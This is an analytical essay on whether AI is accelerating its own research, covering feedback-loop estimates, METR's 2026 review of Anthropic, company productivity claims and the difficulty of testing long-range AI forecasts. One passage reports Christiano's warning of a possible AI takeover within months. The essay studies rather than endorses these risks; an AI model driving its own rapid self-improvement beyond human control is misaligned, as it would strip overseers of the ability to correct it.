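If better algorithms help only as training runs grow, AI abilities will eventually stop improving on fixed hardware. But past algorithms may have suited large training runs because companies expected their runs to grow. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips would look for different methods, and we can't tell from historical data how many they would find.

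### Three links in the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers at the Elasticity Institute, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to make progress self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. AI doesn't have to do all the research for this to happen, and even full automation might not be enough.

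They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort;
- the increase in research effort when AI gains one ECI point;
- the number of ECI points that a given improvement in algorithms adds.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms improved about threefold a year while research inputs also grew about threefold. From Epoch AI's data they estimate the third quantity at 6.5, which means that an ECI point takes roughly 15% more efficient algorithms. The condition is therefore

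1 × (increase in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

and the increase has to be more than about 15%. Suppose that a company improves its algorithms enough to gain one ECI point. Gaining the next point takes about 15% more research effort. If the better model adds less than that, progress slows unless people or new chips make up the difference.

The middle quantity is the hardest to estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speedup with Claude Mythos Preview, which is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The speedup would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that progress is probably not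 yet self-sustaining.

The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. One cited estimate, which includes all stages of training, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the third quantity, which the threefold rate fits better. Tenfold progress would by itself add 15 ECI points a year, about all the growth that Epoch AI has measured, which would mean that larger training runs contributed almost nothing.

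The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. According to the paper, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the latest models add more per point than earlier ones did, the feedback could be stronger than the average suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

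Any acceleration may be brief or narrow. If two processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double the efficiency of the whole. AI may also get better mainly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as speeding up code. That could keep algorithms improving without making AI much better at the rest of the economy's work.

### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

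Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the feedback needs to be about 1.8 times as strong, while Naam claims that it needs to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Much of this difference could come from how much of research one counts as engineers' work. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that labour is only part of research, but to get their 9% they assume that making engineers four times as fast quadruples research effort.

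They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold speedup raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 ECI points this is 3% per point, so the feedback would have to be about five times as strong. Naam's upper figure of 10 would require total research effort to have risen by less than a third.

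Naam's lower figure is therefore plausible for the period the calculation covers, even if one accepts the staff's own estimate of their speedup. Acceleration could still be close, because the strength of the feedback can change quickly. If it doubled every year, for instance, a fivefold shortfall would disappear in a little over two years.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, separates two improvements that the ECI combines. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less computing power. He argues that an explosion requires both.

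As in Davidson's model, the tasks that still need people limit how much even unlimited AI labour can achieve. Research is also limited by how much AI labour the available chips can run. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and its chips can run only as much AI labour as 50 people would provide. Its total research can't exceed the work of 150 people, even if AI can do every task. AI that needs less compute raises this limit because the same chips can run more artificial researchers.

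Tadepalli calculates a return for each improvement. Both have to be above 1.

efficiency return = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so a threefold yearly gain is 1.10. The efficiency of AI on a fixed task grows at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86. In the second line, the time horizon grows at 1.93, and software accounts for 46% of that growth. The 1.31 describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At that value, doubling the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so it reflects how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest.

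AI therefore seems to be learning new tasks fast enough for an explosion, while its cost is falling only just fast enough. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support one. His firmer result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. When the draws were ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, an explosion occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth and none of the slowest fifth.

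The efficiency figure combines four sources that disagree widely. The source that best fits Tadepalli's purpose measures the computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions, which fell 3.2-fold a year among openly available models. Used alone, it gives a return of about 1.4. The source with the lowest estimate counts only the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found equally useful at every scale, and it gives a return of about 0.1. If software gains on fixed hardware were limited to innovations of that kind, an explosion could not happen. Whether they are limited in this way is unresolved, and the 49% is largely an average over the possibilities.

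Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute, which makes his result too favourable to an explosion if experiments are a serious bottleneck. But he leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, too, which the AI Futures Project considers central. His result doesn't contradict that of Cunningham and colleagues, because they ask whether today's models already strengthen research enough, while he asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends in cost and ability continued.

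### METR's investigation at Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, staffing figures and internal forecasts, and conducted about 15 interviews.

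The estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress accelerated 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and including unreleased models raised the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives Anthropic's earlier figure as 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying trend had not changed.

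METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw no sign that bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

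The report is strong evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence about the cause. It doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware, the situation Eth and Davidson describe, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing during the period, though no faster than before. According to Infobae, METR also pointed out that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

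A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. Epoch AI's index has risen more slowly than Anthropic's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. He pays more attention to Anthropic's because programming matters more for the feedback.

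METR's conclusions are only partly independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, finding that its public risk report in August understated the acceleration. But Anthropic supplied the data and redacted much of the evidence. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

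### What the companies measure themselves

The table separates outside measurements from figures that companies produce about their own work.

| Measure | Who produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in public benchmark scores | Epoch AI | faster on three of four measures |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Staff productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls | 12 times the level without AI |
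| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Anthropic | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding | OpenAI | 100-fold growth in six months |

The twelvefold figure is the most dramatic and the least reliable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the figure is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research productivity had really doubled, the feedback would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. But METR called the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

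METR had objected to similar evidence before, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had used a staff survey in arguing that the risk from automated research was low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

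Controlled trials avoid these problems but have become harder to run. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, had them list their tasks in advance, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. As more programmers came to rely on AI, comparing tasks with and without it became less informative.

Anthropic's automation index is more systematic than a poll. Favaro and Wright (2026), who described it for the company, divided Anthropic's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how much of it AI does. Anthropic publishes neither the list of tasks nor the individual scores. The index measures how much work AI leads, which can rise quickly without an equal rise in discoveries if AI takes over the easiest work first.

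Cunningham and colleagues cite two other company figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one measuring activity and the other judgement. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant to an explosion, since choosing good experiments saves computing as well as labour.

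### Christiano and the sceptics

Paul Christiano, who had criticised the 2043 paper for underestimating how fast AI could improve, gave three days of talks after METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, possibly leading to an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had estimated a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028.

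Naam and the September paper's calculation suggest slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may soon run out of easy improvements to algorithms, that much past progress came from better data, and that political opposition could block data centres or new models. Their estimate relies mostly on models from before the summer of 2026, so it doesn't rule out that the feedback has strengthened sharply since then. METR's report makes this more likely than it seemed in September.

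Christiano's forecast of 6 to 12 months requires progress to accelerate beyond twice its historical rate, since at that rate a company makes only two years' worth of ordinary progress in a year. It also requires few bottlenecks in experiments, data or training time. METR's analysis of those bottlenecks would be the best evidence on whether he is right, but Anthropic redacted it.

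## Why twenty-year theories are hard to build and to test

Readers can check a forecast like Christiano's within about a year, but they have to wait much longer to check a theory about the 2040s, and the effects of small mistakes in the theory grow over that time.

### Compounding error

Suppose one forecaster expects effective compute to grow tenfold a year, roughly the rate Genewein and colleagues calculated, and another expects half that rate.

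| Years from now | Growth at 5-fold a year | Growth at 10-fold a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 million | 10 billion | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 10^14 | 10^20 | about 1 million |

The two annual rates in the *International AI Safety Report*, 10-fold and 30-fold, differ by a factor of three, which compounds to a factor of about 3.5 billion over twenty years.

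These figures assume that a forecaster makes the same error every year. If each year's growth factor were instead off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical error after twenty years would be only about 22-fold (2 to the power √20). But forecasting errors often persist. Cotra's forecast, for example, used too low a rate of algorithmic progress from the start. *Better Forecasts*, a guide to forecasting methods, notes that extrapolation is easy to reproduce but often misses changes in what drives a trend.

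A twenty-year forecast also depends on which past data it uses. The US National Academies advise forecasters to use data that are current enough, particularly in fast-changing fields such as information technology. For AI, this can mean basing a twenty-year forecast on two or three years of data, because the time horizon of AI systems has grown faster since 2024 than before.

Errors in an assumed growth rate compound, but they affect forecasts of dates less than forecasts of amounts. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases a billionfold in 9 years. If it grows fivefold a year, the same increase takes just under 13. The two forecasts differ by about four years on the date, but by 500-fold on the amount in year nine. Dates become much more sensitive to assumptions if AI speeds up its own development. In the earlier calculation for a fixed stock of chips, a lower return to research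 increased the time needed for a millionfold improvement in algorithms from 22 months to 67 years.

### Measures that stop working

A benchmark can measure progress only while AI systems get some questions right and others wrong. On a test of 100 questions, a system that succeeds 99% of the time makes one mistake on average, and a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time usually makes none. The better system fails a tenth as often, but it is hard to tell them apart from one run of the test. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated.

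*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios that the think tank Centre for Future Generations completed in April 2025, uses a benchmark that could stop being useful years before some of the scenarios end in 2032. The benchmark is RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, which the Centre chose as a yearly measure of how far AI had automated AI research. A score of 0 corresponds to the starting solution and 1 to a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and the Centre expected the benchmark to saturate before about 1.7. Results were hard to compare even in early 2025, because evaluators had tested newer models on only some of the tasks, and a single task may have raised one model's score a great deal.

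The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids saturation by linking old and new benchmarks, which works as long as enough models are tested on both. Over twenty years, researchers would have to link many generations of benchmarks, and a point gained in 2045 might measure a different kind of ability from a point gained in 2025.

The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but measuring it requires people to write tasks and time others doing them. Having three people each do 100 month-long tasks would require 25 years of skilled work. If the 50% horizon of about 2.5 hours in 2025 doubled every four months, it would reach a working month in two years. Even if it doubled every seven months, after two decades it would reach 26 million working years, far longer than any task a person could do.

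Other measures lose their baseline, as METR's trial of AI-assisted programming did once many programmers relied on AI. A measure can also miss a new source of progress. Someone who chose perplexity as their measure in 2023 would have missed most of the improvement in OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2.

Effective compute has a similar weakness. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, they would be 3.5 billion times as efficient after twenty years. To check this directly, researchers would have to train a model with today's methods and 3.5 billion times as much compute as the future method needs. They could compare very small models instead, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on scale. Researchers also couldn't measure an efficiency ratio for any tasks that the new methods can do but the old ones can't do at any size.

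Even ordinary statistics can change over such a period. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), an article for Open Philanthropy, describes a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older.

### Why detail makes a scenario less probable

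Vague forecasts are hard to refute. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess program would count. Another forecast, from 1977, put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. That forecast can be checked, but the actual figure could easily fall outside such a narrow range.

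Each added detail gives readers something to check but makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, its author should expect 18 to be right. Multiplying the probabilities, as the 2043 paper does, gives only a 12% chance that all twenty are. A scenario can therefore be useful even if at least one of its details is almost certain to be wrong.

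This is a good reason to grade the details separately, as the AI Futures Project did with *AI 2027*. The overall grade still involves judgement, because it depends on how the graders average the results. Some details also matter more than others. If a scenario is right about chip numbers and revenue but wrong about how much AI speeds up research, its later events no longer follow.

### Forecasts that change what happens

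People may act on a forecast and prevent what it describes. If a government reads that hackers will soon have much better AI and strengthens its networks, a year without major attacks could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the warning worked. People can also help make a forecast true by acting on it, for instance when a prediction of high demand persuades investors to pay for chip factories.

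Suppose a forecaster thinks a dangerous development has an 80% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they act, and that her forecast has an even chance of persuading them to act. The overall probability is then 50%. She could reasonably publish any of the three numbers, but readers can't score her forecast unless they know which one she meant.

Stating the condition a forecast depends on only partly solves the problem of testing it. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments do slow it, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

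Kott and Perconti (2018) graded predictions about weapons in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They counted a technology as available once someone had built a working system and qualified it in tests. They did not require its use in combat, because that depends on whether there is a war. AI forecasters can likewise predict what a system will do in tests and leave aside whether a company may sell it. This doesn't help if a government restricts training, because then the system may never exist.

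### The record of technology forecasts

Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated how far the predictions had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.76.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found much lower accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39% of the forecasts it examined for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods did. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so the longer-range forecasts did worse even though they were allowed to miss by more years.

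The two studies' results differ partly because they score forecasts differently. If a 1996 forecast said that a system would exist in 2020 and the system appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, because the system existed by 2020. Under the other rule, the forecast would fail, because the system would have to appear between about 2013 and 2027. The higher figure is evidence that forecasters can often tell which technologies will exist, while the lower figure shows how poorly they predict the dates.

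Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, which supports Brundage's preference for explicit models. But expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, so adding a few years to every date would not correct the error.

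Computing has been easier to forecast than most other technologies. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Albright suggested that this was because steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference, with an average accuracy of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. These results support forecasts of chips more than forecasts of AI's abilities, which have no comparably long and steady record.

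Some subjects remain predictable for decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives scores for forecasts of this kind on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the forecaster ranked every case correctly. Specialists scored 0.97 on the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, while the score for changes to national borders over five years was 0.86, so the subject mattered more than the length of the forecast. But these subjects change much more slowly than AI, and most of the questions were probably easy.

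Researchers disagree about how to read this record. In a 2025 summary for NATO, Kott and Perconti wrote that long-term forecasting can be quite accurate and can guide military research. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post, contrasts Dan Luu's case that futurists have done badly with Karnofsky's more favourable reading. Muehlhauser thought it was difficult to learn much from past exercises, because forecasters rarely gave probabilities and studies seldom included a simple method for comparison. Kott and Perconti removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the 81 military predictions, which makes the forecasters look more confident than they were. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which makes the forecasters look more accurate.

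AI forecasts are still too recent to settle the matter. Participants in the 2022 tournament that tested some of Cotra's inputs forecast on 172 questions, 38 of which have now resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on those 38. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that 69 of 111 AI questions could be scored about four years after Open Philanthropy commissioned them. These samples can be used to compare forecasters over a few years, but they contain no twenty-year forecasts.

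### Five scenarios instead of one forecast

The Centre for Future Generations considered several possible futures rather than predicting one. Its staff chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, and whether one developer would lead its competitors by at least a year. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts then commented on drafts.

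The published version has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI quickly automates AI research or progress remains gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. In Plateau, good data runs short and investors lose interest. In Big AI, a few companies control capable but imperfect systems. The others are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

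Plateau's two endings show that a lot can depend on software even when the hardware is the same. In both, the leading company starts a training run in 2027 with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the result is disappointing, and cheap, modest AI spreads widely. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model that anyone can download, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks.

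Policymakers can use such a set to look for measures that would help in several futures. It is less useful for judging which future to expect, because the Centre for Future Generations assigned no probabilities. Its staff also left out worlds in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm. They said they did this because misuse was more relevant to policy, not because such worlds were unlikely. They also excluded worlds in which there is no treaty, one developer leads by at least a year and the United States is less than a year ahead of China. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but not if it is Chinese, so the rule removes a possibility that policymakers might want to consider.

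The Plateau scenario has already got an important development wrong. In it, an investment drought stops companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026, but the large technology companies were still investing heavily. Because the scenarios have no probabilities attached, this error can't count against the set as a whole. The scenarios are also not fully independent of other theories, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson were among the experts consulted.

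### Drawing futures at random

People who imagine the future in detail tend to choose events that fit one story. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) tried to reduce this bias by leaving part of the choice to chance. He listed developments that might matter before advanced AI, including faster chips, a slowdown in chip progress, better persuasion tools and a global catastrophe. Readers give each one a probability, and a button he made with Asya Bergal uses those probabilities to generate a random future.

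The button treats every possibility as independent. If a reader gives a 50% chance to rapid progress in chips and a 30% chance to stagnation, 15% of the futures will contain both, and the reader has to reject one. Kokotajlo therefore suggested working in steps of five years. Readers enter probabilities for the next five years, draw the events, revise the probabilities in light of what happened, and draw again, until four rounds have covered twenty years.

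Kokotajlo found that his first futures looked too crazy and decided that his probabilities had been too high. A 20% chance looks modest for a single dramatic development, but someone who gives 50 of them that chance will get ten on average. The exercise is good at exposing such mistakes.

The method is much less practical for estimating probabilities. In a set of 100 random futures, an event with a true chance of 10% would typically appear in 7 to 13. Generating that set would take 400 draws, one for each of the four rounds in each future, and the user would have to revise the probabilities after most draws. The method also can't include anything missing from the list. One entry did anticipate an important development, software that completes code and could multiply programmers' productivity.

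### Working out one conditional future

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, explores a single future in depth. An em, or emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as the person would. Hanson assumed that ems become possible and cheap, and used economics and other established fields to infer how they might live and work. People can check such a scenario for contradictions long before anyone knows whether it will happen.

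Hanson also expected the book's analysis to be informative about at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 5% without assuming they held. He later put the chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80%. That figure is a probability rather than a share of situations, so the change from 5% is smaller than it looks.

Hanson became more confident because he expected other software to replace human mental work only gradually. Computers gain on people partly because hardware improves while brains stay the same. Ems would run on the same improving hardware, so other software would lose that advantage. Hanson therefore thought ems would remain competitive at many jobs. He considered it very unlikely that one team would suddenly invent software that could do almost everything.

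Recent evidence partly supports him. The leading American AI companies were close together in 2025, so no team had made a decisive discovery alone. But the same general-purpose models now write text, program and solve mathematical problems, which fits poorly with his view that AI advances by slowly accumulating specialized tools.

Hanson offered to bet at even odds that the book would prove useful. The bet starts when ems cost as little as the median human worker, so it can't be settled if ems never arrive. It measures time in doublings of the world economy, which is sensible if growth might speed up. But Hanson didn't specify how many doublings to wait or what share of world income ems must earn. People would also have to agree on what counts as a useful guide.

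### What can be checked after one, five and ten years

**After one year**, readers can check a theory's starting values and its forecasts of things people already count, such as chips, spending and company revenue. The Centre for Future Generations took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP as the largest training run of 2024 and assumed that the largest run would initially grow 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year. This implies more than 10^27 FLOP for 2025 in every scenario, over twice the largest run Epoch AI lists. Companies don't publish every run, but the initial growth rates look too high.

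One year is usually too short to tell which growth rate is right. The fastest and slowest of those scenarios differ by a factor of 1.4 in their first year, and at threefold annual growth, finishing a training run four months late makes about the same difference.

**After five years**, readers can test claims about how one quantity affects another. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and the growth rate of compute then halves. Under the rule proposed by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the horizon would grow about 20-fold over five years, whereas a theory in which software progress doesn't depend on hardware might predict 380-fold. Even poor measurements could distinguish these results. The test works only if hardware growth slows and evaluators still have suitable tasks.

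After ten years, readers can judge many forecasts of major milestones and economic change, because companies will have had time to adopt earlier AI capabilities and a burst of progress will look different from lasting acceleration. Some forecasts will still be unresolved. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder extended to 2070, so even if none existed in 2036, one could still arrive within that range.

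Forecasters can prepare for these later checks by saying what should replace a benchmark if it saturates. For claims that no benchmark captures, Muehlhauser mentions having human judges decide whether a loosely worded forecast came true, although this can be prohibitively expensive.
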